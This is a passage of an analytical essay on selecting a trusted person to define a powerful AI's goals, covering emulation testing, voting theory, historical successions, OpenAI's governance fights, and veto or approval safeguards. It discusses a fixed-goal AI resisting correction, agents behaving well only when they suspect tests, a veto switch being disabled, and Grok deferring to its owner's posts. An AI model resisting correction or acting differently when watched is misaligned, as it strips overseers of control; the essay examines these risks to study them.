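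AI could help more by searching a candidate's records than by judging their motives. A language model could go through 200,000 emails that a candidate sent over thirty years, which is more than a committee could read. Selectors could ask it to find every occasion on which the candidate had power over somebody who could do nothing for them in return, and then read those emails themselves. This would show them how the candidate actually behaved, mostly before the candidate had heard of the role. However, they would also be reading the private messages of thousands of people who aren't candidates.

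### Simulating people from interviews

A more ambitious use of AI is to simulate the candidate and question the simulation. Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, simulated 1,052 Americans. An AI interviewer talked to each of them for about two hours, first about their life story and then about their views on society. The researchers then gave each transcript to a language model and told it to answer new questions as that person would.

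To score the simulations, the researchers asked the real people the same questions twice, two weeks apart. On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, people gave the same answer the second time about 81% of the time. The simulations matched people's first answers about 69% of the time. Dividing 69 by 81 gives the paper's best-known result, that the simulations matched people's answers 85% as accurately as the people repeated them. In economic games such as the Dictator Game, the equivalent score was a correlation of 0.66.

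Some of this accuracy comes from general patterns in what people are like. Simulations given only basic facts such as age, sex, race and politics scored 71% on the survey instead of 85%. Suppose 90% of people say they would return a lost wallet. A simulation that always answers "yes" will be right 90% of the time, but it can't identify anyone who would keep the wallet.

Tianyi Peng and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins*. They built simulations of people from each person's answers to hundreds of questions, then compared the simulations with the real people in 19 new studies. The simulations were about 75% accurate, but so were generic ones based only on demographics. The correlation between simulated and real answers was about 0.2. The personal details improved this correlation, so the simulations captured something about individuals, but less than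 a selector would need.

The interviews also contain only what people chose to tell the interviewer. If an impostor spends two hours describing a generous life, the language model will simulate a generous person. A simulation built from private records would be harder to fake, but the model would still have to fill gaps in the records, probably with what people typically say or with habits from its own training.

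There is also no way to check a simulation's answer to the most important question, which is what the candidate would do with control of an AI. Park and colleagues could compare each simulated survey answer with the real person's answer, but here the candidate can only offer another prediction. The two predictions may agree because both reflect how the candidate would like to behave.

### Testing a copy

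A whole brain emulation would avoid much of this guesswork. It is a hypothetical program that reproduces a particular brain in enough detail to behave as its owner would, including in ways the owner would never mention in an interview. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) cites a roadmap suggesting that such emulations might be feasible by mid-century.

Shulman was mainly interested in groups of copies whose members would sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Such a group could save one copy with trustworthy motives and make any number of new copies from it. Testers could check a copy's motives through exhaustive psychological tests, staged situations, and direct observation of its software. Each new copy would work for a short time and then consent to deletion before its values could drift. HCH also relies on many copies that each work briefly, so Shulman's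 tests would suit it well.

Repeating one moment would let testers measure things that nobody can measure in a living person. Someone does a kind act when *wb* + *r* > *c*. Testers could wake the same saved copy many times and offer it a chance to do 100 units of good for a stranger (*b*), asking it to give up a different amount (*c*) each time. They could convince it that nobody would find out, which removes the part of *r* that comes from reputation, and that it would forget the act immediately, which removes most of the lasting satisfaction. If the copy agrees to give up 30 units but refuses to give up 31, its *w* is about 0.3. A living candidate would remember the earlier offers and might try to be consistent.

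This works only if the copy believes what the testers tell her. Shulman does not discuss whether copies would suspect a test, but a candidate who knew about the plan would have good reason to. Each copy would remember everything up to the scan, including why she agreed to it. If testers told her that the scan had failed and she could go home, she might remember reading that they would say this. Testers could instead scan people who had never heard of the role, but only without their informed consent.

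An impostor who suspects tests can behave well until she is sure that a situation is real, so passing even a million tests would not show that her motives were good. Testers could make the real work indistinguishable from the tests, so that she never knew when it was safe to cheat. That might keep her honest for an afternoon in HCH, but it would be much harder to keep up for centuries, because she would have time to look for flaws in the illusion.

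If a copy doesn't suspect it is being tested and behaves well in *n* independent tests, the testers can be 95% confident that its rate of bad behaviour in such situations is below about 3/*n*. After a million tests with no failures, the rate could still be three in a million. If the copies' failures were independent and their situations resembled the tests, an HCH tree with 111,111 copies would then have up to a 28% chance of containing at least one that behaved badly. But copies near the top of the tree would face temptations that are hard to stage in a test.

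Short tests can't show what the candidate would want after 300 years of thought, but with a fast enough computer, testers could emulate all 300 years. The emulation would produce the value function that Christiano's 2012 recipe calls for, so they wouldn't need to predict it. They would have to judge it, and it might be a long piece of mathematics resting on arguments that took 300 years to develop. If it gave a high value to something strange, they would be in Carlsmith's position with the tiny machines. They could reject it and run the deliberation again with different books. But if they ran it 1,000 times and kept the result they liked best, the AI would be following the testers' taste at least as much as the candidate's judgment.

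Recording every simulated neuron would not settle the matter either. The recording would be free of the noise that limits today's scanners, but testers would still face Kim and Kim's difficulty of working out which patterns amount to caring about someone. Emulation would at least let them test their guesses. If they thought some pattern was concern for a stranger, they could suppress it in one copy and see whether that copy stopped helping.

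If the copies are conscious, such experiments may be seriously wrong. Testers would deceive and tempt them, alter their brains and delete them, perhaps millions of times. The candidate could agree to this beforehand, but a copy might change its mind once it learned that it was the one to be deleted. If it believed that a person doesn't survive as a copy, it might see its deletion as a killing, even if another copy carried on. In a survey of philosophers that Shulman cites, more than a third thought or leaned towards thinking that a person would survive having their body destroyed and an exact copy built elsewhere, while slightly fewer thought that the person would die.

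Testing a copy for cruelty also requires a victim. A crude puppet could reveal to the copy that it is being tested, but a victim realistic enough to fool the copy might be able to suffer. Requiring consent could also distort the choice of candidate. Someone who readily agrees to have a million copies of herself tested may be unusually generous, or may not care what happens to minds she considers disposable.

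The same methods would be useful to people with bad aims, such as a dictator who wanted perfectly loyal police and could use the selectors' tests with hardly any changes. Shulman points out that one saved copy could staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force, with a fresh copy replacing each worker before it had time to change its mind. This could protect a liberal constitution or create a permanent totalitarian state.

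## Who would choose, and by what procedure?

A dictator and an honest committee could run the same tests, so a candidate's results are only as trustworthy as the people who report them. Selectors have to be honest enough to appoint the best candidate over a friend, and perceptive enough to recognize the best one. Whoever chooses the selectors needs much the same qualities, and so does whoever chooses those people, which leads to a regress.

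Adding levels of selection can lower the chance of choosing a trustworthy person. Suppose a trustworthy committee has a 90% chance of making a trustworthy appointment, and an untrustworthy committee always makes a bad one. If a trustworthy committee appoints the person directly, the chance of success is 90%. If it instead appoints a second committee, which appoints a third, which appoints the person, the chance falls to 0.9³, or about 73%. Another level helps only if its members judge people better than the committee that appointed them.

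Being a selector is easier in some ways than holding the role. A selector has to behave well for only a few months, with colleagues watching, and many people who would misuse great power can still assess others fairly. But a selector's vote is worth a lot of money. If the role is worth $1 trillion to an impostor, and 51 of 101 selectors can award it, the impostor could bribe each of the 51 with $19 billion and still profit.

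Honest selectors can also be wrong. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed in 1785 that a majority of independent judges is more reliable than any one of them if each is right more often than not. If 101 selectors compare two candidates and each is right 60% of the time, as with the weak test of altruism, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But adding selectors makes the group less reliable when each is more likely to be wrong than right. If an accomplished impostor can fool each of the 101 selectors 60% of the time, the majority will choose the impostor about 98% of the time.

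The regress came up early in the debate about CEV. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004), a reader suggests that a few rare individuals might have better wishes than humanity as a whole. Yudkowsky replies that an AI can learn what "better" or "wiser" means only from somebody's judgment. In his view, programmers who wrote down their own criteria of wisdom and kindness and had the AI search for leaders who met them would be "taking over the world by proxy". He also asks why the AI shouldn't idealize everyone if even the best people need idealizing.

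Selectors could answer that the starting point matters, because idealization may leave a selfish person selfish. Yudkowsky worried that only 20% of people might be nice even after extrapolation, and that the other 80% could then vote for a rule that lets anyone create and torture innocent minds on their own computers. If CEV turned out badly, he would have let the programmers abandon it and try something else, such as extrapolating an imaginary civilization of exceptionally nice people. Somebody would then have to decide who counts as nice, so his fallback leads to the same regress.

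Yudkowsky, however, wanted the programmers to decide as little as possible. If the first version failed, they could try perhaps three in all, which he counted as 1.6 bits of influence over the future, where one bit is a choice between two options. Picking one person out of eight billion takes about 33 bits. The selectors' real influence would be smaller if many of those people would reach similar conclusions, but it would probably still be far more than he thought programmers should have.

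### A reason to fight

One of Yudkowsky's stated aims for CEV was to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the "initial dynamic", the process that first works out what the AI should do. If that process gives some people's wishes priority, everyone else has a reason to take over the project, sabotage it, or finish a rival AI first.

Yudkowsky imagines a man called Dennis, who thinks that he ought to own the world. Anyone may advise the programmers on whether to listen to Dennis, but the programmers delete the adviser's own name before reading the advice. Nobody can then recommend themselves, and hardly anybody would recommend Dennis, so people have to suggest a general policy. Yudkowsky thinks that the natural policy is to include everyone.

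His other example is a team of terrorists building an AI. They are cautious enough to fear their own mistakes, so they ask what advice they would give to an atheist American Jew building one. "Follow the Qur'an" is useless, because he would ignore it. The advice has to be something he would also want them to follow. Neither side would accept the other's wisest man, but Yudkowsky suggests that both could accept an AI that idealizes the whole world.

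A standard economic model of contests gives an idea of how much people might spend on such a fight. It assumes that each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. If winning is worth *V* more than losing, two equal sides each spend *V*/4, or half of *V* in total. Ten equal sides spend 90% of *V* in total.

*V* is the difference between having your own candidate in the role and having somebody else's, so it would be small if everyone believed the candidates were reliable altruists. If the Chinese and American governments both thought a certain nurse from Uruguay would treat their citizens alike, neither would gain much by replacing her. So a one-person design doesn't have to cause a fight. But the nurse would need to convince both governments that she was impartial, and each would suspect the other of having already influenced her.

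CEV may not remove the motive to fight either. Dennis would still prefer to own the world, and people who expect humanity to outvote them would still prefer a different process. Yudkowsky admitted that handing the decision to humanity is a decision by the programmers, and that he didn't know whether even the cautious projects would have anything left to fight over. Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, complained that the argument discounts the politics of AI design. This seems fair, because Yudkowsky called politics a distraction and worried more about well-meaning researchers who would get the technical work wrong.

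### When the candidates are also the voters

Rivals who can't agree on a person might agree to let a respected group pick one of its own members, as monks elect an abbot. The members may have known each other for decades, which would give them better evidence than an outside committee has. But anyone who hopes to win has a reason to vote dishonestly. If Anna and Ben are tied and Anna has the last vote, she loses by voting for Ben, even if she thinks he is the better choice.

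Holzman and Moulin (2013), in *Impartial Nominations for a Prize*, call a voting rule impartial if nobody's vote can affect whether they themselves win. They assume that each person's only selfish interest is in winning, and that everyone also has a disinterested opinion about who else deserves to win. Under an impartial rule, nobody can gain by misreporting that opinion.

*Sum of Us* (Alon, Fischer and colleagues, 2009) shows with a group of two that this requirement is very restrictive. Anna and Ben each vote for the other, and the rule picks Anna. If Ben withdraws his vote, Anna must still win, because otherwise Ben could make himself the winner by withdrawing it. The rule then picks Anna, who has no votes, over Ben, who has the only one.

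Larger groups have the same trouble, even if they only want to shorten a list. Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla must eliminate one of the three, and each may vote or abstain. They want a rule that never eliminates the only person with any votes, and under which nobody's vote affects whether they themselves stay. If nobody votes, the rule still has to eliminate someone, say Carla. Now take the four cases in which Carla abstains, and Anna and Ben each either vote for Carla or abstain. The rule keeps two people in each case, which makes eight places in total. Carla gets three of them, because she has the only votes in every case except the one where nobody votes. Anna gets an even number, because for each choice Ben makes, she stays either in both of the cases or in neither. The same is true of Ben. Three plus two even numbers is odd, so the total can't be eight, and no rule can meet both requirements.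 Alon and colleagues prove that this is true for a group of any size, however many members the rule keeps, unless it keeps everyone.

Requiring everyone to nominate exactly one other person helps only a little. Holzman and Moulin prove that no impartial rule can then guarantee both that the winner has at least one nomination and that a person nominated by everyone else wins. One of their rules divides the group into districts. Anyone with a majority in their own district becomes a local winner, and the local winner with the most support from people who aren't local winners wins overall. If no district produces a local winner, the prize goes to a default person named in advance, who may have received no nominations. Somebody still has to choose the default person, so the regress remains.

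All these results concern rules that don't use randomness. *Optimal Impartial Selection* (Fischer and Klimm, 2013) describes a rule that considers people one at a time, in random order. The first person becomes the provisional leader. Each newcomer's score is the number of votes they have from people already considered, excluding the current leader's vote, and a newcomer who beats the leader takes over. Nobody's vote can hurt their own chances, because it counts for a rival only when the voter can no longer win.

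On average, the winner under this rule has at least half as many votes as the most popular person. No impartial rule can guarantee more, as the group of two shows. When Anna and Ben nominate each other, at least one of them, say Anna, has no more than a 50% chance of winning. If she withdraws her vote for Ben, an impartial rule can't change her chance, but she is now the only one who has received a vote. The winner then has at most half a vote on average, while Anna, the most popular person, has one.

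That limit comes from contests with hardly any votes. *A Near-Optimal Mechanism for Impartial Selection* (2014) shows that an impartial rule can come close to the maximum when the most popular person has enough votes. An outsider's prediction of who will be most popular can also help. In *Impartial Selection with Predictions*, Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm (2025) study groups in which everyone casts one vote. They put the predicted person last in the random order, where nearly all the votes for that person count. The winner then has as many votes as anyone if the prediction is right, and at least half the maximum on average if it is wrong.

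So a group can vote honestly on its own members without losing much, as long as each member cares only about winning and acts alone. Neither condition is likely to hold here. People who will live under the AI care a great deal about who wins if they don't. *Peer Selection with Friends and Enemies* (Bloch, Dutta and Dziubiński, 2025) studies members who would rather see a friend win than a stranger, and a stranger than an enemy. An organiser who knows all the relationships can ask about each member only people who are neither friends nor enemies of that member. This works if, for every two members, at least one other person is neutral towards both. If the organiser doesn't know the relationships, no rule can both make honesty everyone's best policy and always pick a qualified person when there is one.

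Groups can also coordinate their votes. Alon and colleagues show that a rule that prevents every group from gaining by lying together can hardly do better than picking a member at random.

A bigger limitation for selectors is that the theory either treats winning votes as the goal or assumes that voters already know who qualifies. In Bloch and colleagues' model, every member knows who has the trait, and the only difficulty is getting them to say so. Friends rating each other's honesty and compassion barely agree, so even honest voters would probably favor charm. *Peer Selection with Noisy Assessments* (2021) doesn't assume that voters are accurate. Its method uses reviewers' own assessments to identify the less accurate ones and gives them less weight, which improved the choices in its tests. But selectors have no known correct answers about altruism to check reviewers against. If they measured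 accuracy by agreement with other reviewers, the one member who had seen through a popular impostor would seem the least accurate.

The group choosing the person could bar its own members from the role, so that their votes would have no effect on their own chances. Members could still favour friends or take bribes, and somebody would have to decide who joined the group.

### Venice, Rome and Athens

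People have chosen rulers in many ways, and most of the procedures make sense as protection against a particular danger. The Venetians feared that one family would buy or bully its way to permanent power. From 1268 until the republic fell in 1797, they elected their head of state, the doge, as follows:

1. The Great Council, which came to consist of the city's nobles, drew lots for 30 of its members, and then for 9 of the 30.
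2. The 9 named 40 people, and lots reduced the 40 to 12.
3. The 12 named 25, and lots reduced the 25 to 9.
4. The 9 named 45, and lots reduced the 45 to 11.
5. The 11 named 41, and the 41 elected the doge, who needed at least 25 votes.

A rich family that wanted to bribe the 41 couldn't know who they would be until the last moment. This is a good defense against the $19 billion bribe, because the impostor wouldn't know whom to pay. The small groups also needed large majorities to name anyone. For example, at least seven of the first nine had to approve each of their 40 nominees, so a faction with a bare majority couldn't fill the next round with its allies.

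The Venetians chose their doge through a procedure of lots and large majorities, which was meant to protect against factions and did little to test a candidate's motives. In 1354 they elected Marino Faliero, an elderly and experienced commander and diplomat. Within a year he was plotting to make himself prince, and they beheaded him. Selectors might copy this procedure, but they would still need a way to tell who would behave like Faliero.

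In second-century Rome, the main danger in the succession was that an emperor's son might be a fool or a brute. An emperor could instead adopt a grown man whose conduct he had watched for years. Nerva adopted Trajan in 97, and Hadrian succeeded Trajan in 117 through an adoption that some Romans suspected was a fraud. Hadrian adopted Antoninus Pius in 138 on condition that Antoninus adopt Marcus Aurelius. The historian Edward Gibbon thought the human race had never been happier than under these emperors.

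Adoption deals with the regress by having each good ruler choose the next, but it fails once one of them chooses badly. Marcus Aurelius wrote a book of private reflections on how to be a better man, and probably has the best reputation for wisdom of any Roman emperor. He made his son Commodus co-emperor in 177. Commodus ruled alone from 180, became a violent and erratic tyrant who fought as a gladiator, and was murdered in 192.

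The Romans may never have had a policy of choosing the best man. None of the four emperors before Marcus Aurelius had a living son when he settled the succession, but Marcus had Commodus. Marcus may also have accepted a worse ruler to avoid a civil war, since anyone with a grievance could have used a rejected heir as a figurehead. Either way, selectors can't assume that a wise and well-meaning person will be good at choosing another.

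Athens used lots to fill its Council of 500 and most of its public offices. Bribes and charm don't affect a lottery, and people who crave power win no more often than anyone else who enters. The Athenians used lots only for jobs they thought an ordinary citizen could do, and elected their generals. Most officials served one-year terms alongside colleagues and faced an audit at the end. A lottery for the role of trusted person would most likely appoint someone of average altruism. If 4.5% of adults are psychopaths, as one estimate suggests, it would appoint a psychopath about one time in 22.

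Choosing the selectors by lot is much safer. A random jury of 101 people would contain four or five psychopaths on average, and they would almost never be a majority. Nobody has to judge who is fit to join a random jury, so it comes closer to ending the regress than any other procedure here. Somebody would still have to draw up the list of names, decide what evidence the jury saw, and run the draw honestly. A skilled impostor might easily fool a jury of ordinary people. The procedure would also work only if whoever controlled the AI accepted the jury's verdict.

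### OpenAI's founders and its board

The people who build powerful AI have already argued about who should control it. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, partly because they didn't trust Google. In a May 2015 email to Musk, included in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman doubted that anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first.

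In 2017 OpenAI's founders decided that they needed a company that could raise billions of dollars, and had to agree on who would run it. OpenAI (2024) published many of their emails while Musk was suing it. Its commentary is one side's account, but the emails date from the 2017 dispute. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", though he expected this to change quickly. He proposed a board that would grow to 12 or 16 people, each with a deep understanding of technology and "strong & sensible morals", and thought he should probably lose if all the others opposed him. All but one of the existing members would have to approve each new one, so the first few directors would have largely determined who joined them.

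On 20 September 2017, Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman, telling Musk that the plan could leave him with "unilateral absolute control" over AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI at least as capable as people in every area). Musk had said he didn't want such control. They doubted this would last, because he had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, while also saying he hated being a chief executive. Selectors hoping to find a reluctant ruler would have the same trouble interpreting a candidate who claimed to dislike a position of power but insisted on holding it.

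They had doubts about Altman too. They wrote that his reasons for wanting the title of chief executive kept changing, and asked whether AGI was really his main motivation and how it related to his political goals. They also admitted that they had kept quiet because they feared losing their partners, and that the prospect of making money within two or three years had influenced their decisions.

Four people who had worked together for nearly two years, and knew what was at stake, couldn't establish each other's motives by asking. Sutskever and Brockman therefore tried to avoid depending on anyone's motives. They thought it was a bad idea to create a structure that would let Musk become a dictator if he chose to, when other structures were possible. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and that discussions were over.

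The dispute also largely fits Yudkowsky's argument. OpenAI's founders feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI company DeepMind, could create an AGI dictatorship. According to an earlier OpenAI statement, Musk said when he left that Google needed a relevant competitor and that he would build one himself. He founded a rival company, xAI, in 2023. By then, distrust of one possible dictator had helped produce two more AI companies, each with a powerful man near the top, though commercial motives would probably have produced some competitors anyway.

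Altman became chief executive after this struggle, as ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* recounts. On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed him, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, and most of its members had no shares in the company. But more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, many to join Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

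Outsiders could not easily tell what the board had known. Fortune (2023) relayed a Reuters report that several researchers had warned the board about a discovery that could threaten humanity. A law firm hired by the new board concluded in March 2024 that a breakdown of trust, not concern about the safety of OpenAI's products, had led to Altman's dismissal. It also found that the directors had acted within their authority, but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him.

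The directors had the legal power to choose, but in practice the employees and Microsoft could overrule them. The employees knew Altman better than most outsiders did, so their support is some evidence in his favour. Many also stood to make a lot of money from a planned share sale, which the crisis had put at risk. Any selectors would face similar pressure if they passed over the person an AI company's staff and investors wanted.

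Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI could have let a federal judge decide who ran one of the world's leading AI companies. Musk accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a moneymaking business. He wanted both men removed from their posts, according to Ruwitch (2026), and Fortune (2026) reports that he asked for $150 billion to go to a charitable trust. On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, the jury took two hours to find that he had sued too late. According to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), the verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims.

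The verdict therefore didn't settle whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its mission, or whether anyone should trust them. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Jury Hands Victory to Sam Altman and OpenAI* reports that several witnesses, including former colleagues, described Altman as untruthful. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the trial exposed the flaws and outsize ambitions of the few billionaires steering the technology. Sworn testimony from people who have worked closely with a candidate is about the best evidence selectors could hope for. Here it came out years after Altman got the job, in a case decided on a filing deadline, and it didn't change OpenAI's governance.

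### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's posts

An AI can also come to rely on one person's views without anybody choosing that person. Elon Musk's company xAI released the chatbot Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. Two days later, as he describes in *Grok* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison asked it for a one-word answer about whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Before replying, it searched the social network X for Musk's posts on the subject. The Decoder (2025) reported that other users saw the same thing when they asked about abortion and immigration, although xAI had not officially instructed the model to follow Musk's views. The Star's *Elon Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views* (2025) reports that Grok "sometimes" looked for Musk's position before giving an opinion.

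Willison (2025) also quoted xAI's explanation. When a user asked the model what it thought, its reasoning was that as an AI it had no opinion, but that xAI had made it. It therefore looked up what xAI or Musk had said, to align itself with the company.

This differs from the proposals because Grok looked up what Musk had posted and did not try to work out what he would conclude after long reflection. Grok also only answered questions, so it had much less effect than an AI with real power would. But xAI's explanation suggests that a model with no instructions about whose judgment to follow may follow its owner's. If selectors never agree on a person, or never meet, the role might go by default to whoever owns the company. xAI changed Grok's instructions within a few days of the complaints. It could do so easily because users could see the searches and Grok had no means of stopping anyone from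 editing its prompt.

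## Can the arrangement survive a wrong choice?

Unlike Grok, an AI with a fixed goal would have a reason to resist correction, because changing the goal would make it worse at achieving the current one. Yudkowsky concluded that an AI maximizing a constant utility function won't let anyone tamper with that function. If selectors gave such an AI an impostor's values, they probably couldn't remove them, so they might want an arrangement whose outcome is tolerable even if they choose the wrong person.

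### An altruist who gives the power away

A person with good motives might use the role to hand the decision to a wider group. The virtual person in Christiano's 2012 proposal, for example, could report a value function that scores each future by how well it fits the idealized wishes of everyone alive. They could do this without knowing whether tiny machines matter more than puppies, as long as they saw that other people should have a say and could describe the handover well enough for an AI to carry it out.

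Suppose that 90% of the people selectors might appoint have good motives. Of those, 30% would reach good conclusions about everything on their own, and 80% would manage a good handover of power to a wider group. If the group then decides well, handing over raises the chance of a good result from 27% to 72%. Making the person wiser could not raise it above 90%, because the other 10% would keep the power. A designer could force the handover by building it into the AI, but then the person would have nothing to decide and the design would be CEV.

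Handing over still takes some wisdom. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later reference page on CEV, describes a trap. Suppose that delegates for everyone's idealized wishes bargain over the future, and that if they fail to agree, one person picked at random decides everything. Of these people, 99% would create a future worth 1 to everyone else, and 1% would create a hell worth −100. To everyone else, failing to agree is then worth

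0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01,

which is worse than getting nothing. The 1% can therefore demand practically everything as the price of an agreement. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with spotting this, and writes that anyone who can't reliably see the problem isn't smart enough to implement CEV, possibly including himself. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* goes further and argues that any AI built to do what a group wants has an inherent flaw.

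Even a fair-minded person would have to decide what fairness requires. A commenter on the Arbital page imagines becoming dictator of the world tomorrow and wanting to be fair. The commenter could divide all resources equally among living people or leave everything as it is, but people would justifiably object to either. So one person's judgment would determine who belonged to the group and how it decided, even though the group would make the later decisions.

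Handing over power protects against a well-meaning person's mistakes and odd opinions. It protects against drift only if the handover happens early, because someone who plans to give up power after 300 years of thought may no longer want to by then. It doesn't protect against bad motives. It could also make things worse if the well-meaning person was better than the people who took over.

### Three people instead of one

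*In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic*, an essay that would start CEV from a small group of distinguished people, rejects the one-person version because any individual might be a psychopath. It expects the risk to shrink as the group grows. Suppose that each of three people is unsuitable with probability 0.1, independently of the others, and that a majority decides. The chance that at least two are unsuitable is

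3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

That is less than a third of the risk with one person. With five people it falls below 0.01.

These figures assume that each person's suitability is independent of the others', but the same selectors would probably choose all three with the same tests. Suppose there is a 5% chance that impostors have learned to beat the tests, in which case all three appointees are impostors. Otherwise each is unsuitable with probability 0.053, independently, so the overall risk for any one of them is still 10%. The chance of an unsuitable majority is now 5.8%, and adding more people could not bring it below 5%. If the three always turn out good or bad together, the chance of an unsuitable majority is 10%, the same as the risk with one person.

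The risk per person may also be far higher than 0.1. In the earlier example with impostors who pass every test, someone who had passed three tests was 94% likely to be unsuitable. A majority of three such people would be unsuitable about 99% of the time.

The essay suggests using living winners of the scientific Nobel Prizes, but admits that they might all fall under the influence of one person or ideology. A reader objected that the laureates differ from other people mostly in being clever, and idealization would make anyone clever anyway. Filling each seat by a different method would probably be better. One seat could go to a kidney donor, another to someone nominated by her former employees, and the last to someone chosen by a committee in another country. Each method might be worse than the best one available, but a single trick would be less likely to work on all of them.

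A single impostor can cause trouble even when the other two members are altruists. If each member independently has a 10% chance of being an impostor, there is a 24% chance that the group contains exactly one. That person can do little if the altruists agree. But the altruists may want very different futures, and the impostor could then give the deciding vote to whichever of them offered more. Requiring unanimity would prevent impostors from imposing anything unless all three members were impostors, which has a 0.1% chance. However, a single impostor could then block every decision until the others made concessions, and there is a 27% chance that the group contains at least one impostor.

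With more people, the selectors have more vetting to do, and the designer needs a rule for combining the three people's views, which the one-person design was meant to avoid. But the result is no longer one person's judgment, at least if the three don't defer to the most persuasive one.

The virtual person could also create a community, which might catch mistakes and slow drift in their values. In the discussion under *formalizing value extrapolation*, Christiano expected this to be one of the first things they would do, using copies of themselves, emulations of other people, or people from simulated worlds like Earth. One reader thought that organizing the community, keeping it productive and preventing everyone's values from drifting was far too hard for one person. The community would also not protect against an impostor, who would choose its members and could remove any who objected.

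### The Last Judge

Another possibility is to let someone stop the AI without letting them steer it. In his 2004 paper on CEV, Yudkowsky considered a "Last Judge", someone chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who would look at the predicted outcome before the AI acted on it and answer only yes or no. This fits his view that programmers may abandon a CEV but must not adjust it to suit themselves. He wasn't sure a Last Judge would be necessary, and warned that one would be hard to set up safely.

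Selectors could use such a judge to check the trusted person's conclusions. Suppose the trusted person and the judge each have a 10% chance of being an impostor, independently. An impostor judge approves everything, while an honest judge rejects 70% of impostors' plans and 20% of good plans. Adding the judge lowers the chance that an impostor's plan goes ahead from 10% to 3.7%, but creates a 16% chance that a good plan is blocked. If a rejection is final, the judge is worth having only if a bad future is more than about 2.6 times as much worse than stopping as a good future is better. Many people would accept that a bad future is that bad, given what an impostor could do with the whole future. If a rejection only means trying again, blocking a good plan does less harm.

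But trying again also gives the judge more power. A judge who can keep rejecting plans until a favourite turns up among sixteen has four bits of influence by Yudkowsky's measure, instead of one. The judge might also have influence without rejecting anything, if the people being idealized guess what will pass and adjust their wishes to match. Arbital suggests removing any concern about being checked from the extrapolation, but this would be difficult for a virtual person who had read about Last Judges before the scan.

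An impostor serving as the judge could do much less harm than one in the main role. They could take a bribe to approve a bad plan, or reject a good one out of spite, but they couldn't reserve a galaxy for themselves or write their religion into the value function. The role may still call for an unusual altruist, because the judge might have to die to save everyone from a bad future. Arbital mentions possibly putting the judge in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no, so that the programmers learn nothing else.

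A good judge could also be wrong. Yudkowsky thinks that if Americans of 1800 had seen the America of 2000, even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether abolishing slavery was a good idea if it led there. A judge who is easily shocked would therefore block moral progress, while one who is very hard to shock might approve an atrocity that came with a good argument. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI follows infants' wishes so literally that they never grow into human adults. The judge would see the grieving parents, read the philosophers' justifications, and have to decide. Yudkowsky didn't expect to get ten questions like that right himself.

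*The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* gives several reasons not to rely on a veto, even if the judge is trustworthy. The off switch might not work, or reckless people might remove it. If a rival was about to launch something worse, a careful team might also decide after repeated rejections that the switch must be faulty, and disable it.

The essay's main concern is with versions that give the switch to an idealized judge. If the designers misunderstand how to idealize people, they may make the same mistake with both the judge and the person being judged. If they try to guard against this by accepting only an idealized judge who approves of the idealization procedure, they will favour judges who can't see what is wrong with it. The essay compares a veto to a seatbelt, which makes a sensible driver safer but endangers one who thinks it makes crashes harmless.

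A veto protects mainly against disasters that the judge can recognize. An impostor who kept 0.01% of the future and left the rest alone might well get past the veto. The plan would still rely on one person's judgment, though a second person could refuse it.

Arbital describes a broader version, in which idealized versions of the people who built the AI approve or reject the result of extrapolating humanity's wishes. Selectors could reverse this and let idealized humanity vote yes or no on one person's conclusions. Bribing one judge would no longer work, but the designer would have to extrapolate the judgment of billions of people to answer a single question.

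### Asking about each action

Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* defines a possible world's value by "my" idealized judgment of it. Once a designer specifies whose judgment that is, the definition fixes the value of every future. If the selectors discover a year later that they chose an impostor, the AI's goal will still be what the impostor would have wanted.

The approval-directed AI that Christiano described in 2014 instead chooses one action at a time by predicting Hugh's ratings. At the hospital, it might move some money to vaccines this month because it predicts that Hugh would approve. If nurses then report that the clinics have no fridges, it can predict that he would approve of moving the money back.

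Christiano thought such an AI would fail more gently than one with a fixed goal. If Hugh was apathetic and rated actions carelessly, the AI would do mediocre work and people would notice, but it would not try to reshape the world according to a misunderstanding. Hugh could also think for a few hours instead of centuries, which leaves little time for his thinking to drift. Christiano worried that a much longer process might make a person care less about the real world, or come to believe they were living in a simulation.

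The drawback is that the AI acts only on what Hugh can appreciate. An approval-directed chess player makes moves that look good to Hugh, even when it could find better ones. Christiano hoped to reduce this limitation by improving the overseer and the AI together, in small steps. For instance, Hugh might approve a wiser overseer to replace him. One reader pointed out that a manipulator would then need to fool Hugh only once.

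None of this helps if Hugh is an impostor, because the AI would be just as ready to do selfish things he approved of. The decisions still rest on one person's judgment, which is less considered than the 2012 proposal calls for. The protection comes from other people having time to object and the power to replace him. If they had a 20% chance each year of finding him out and removing him, he would last five years on average, whereas under a fixed definition his values would last as long as the AI did.

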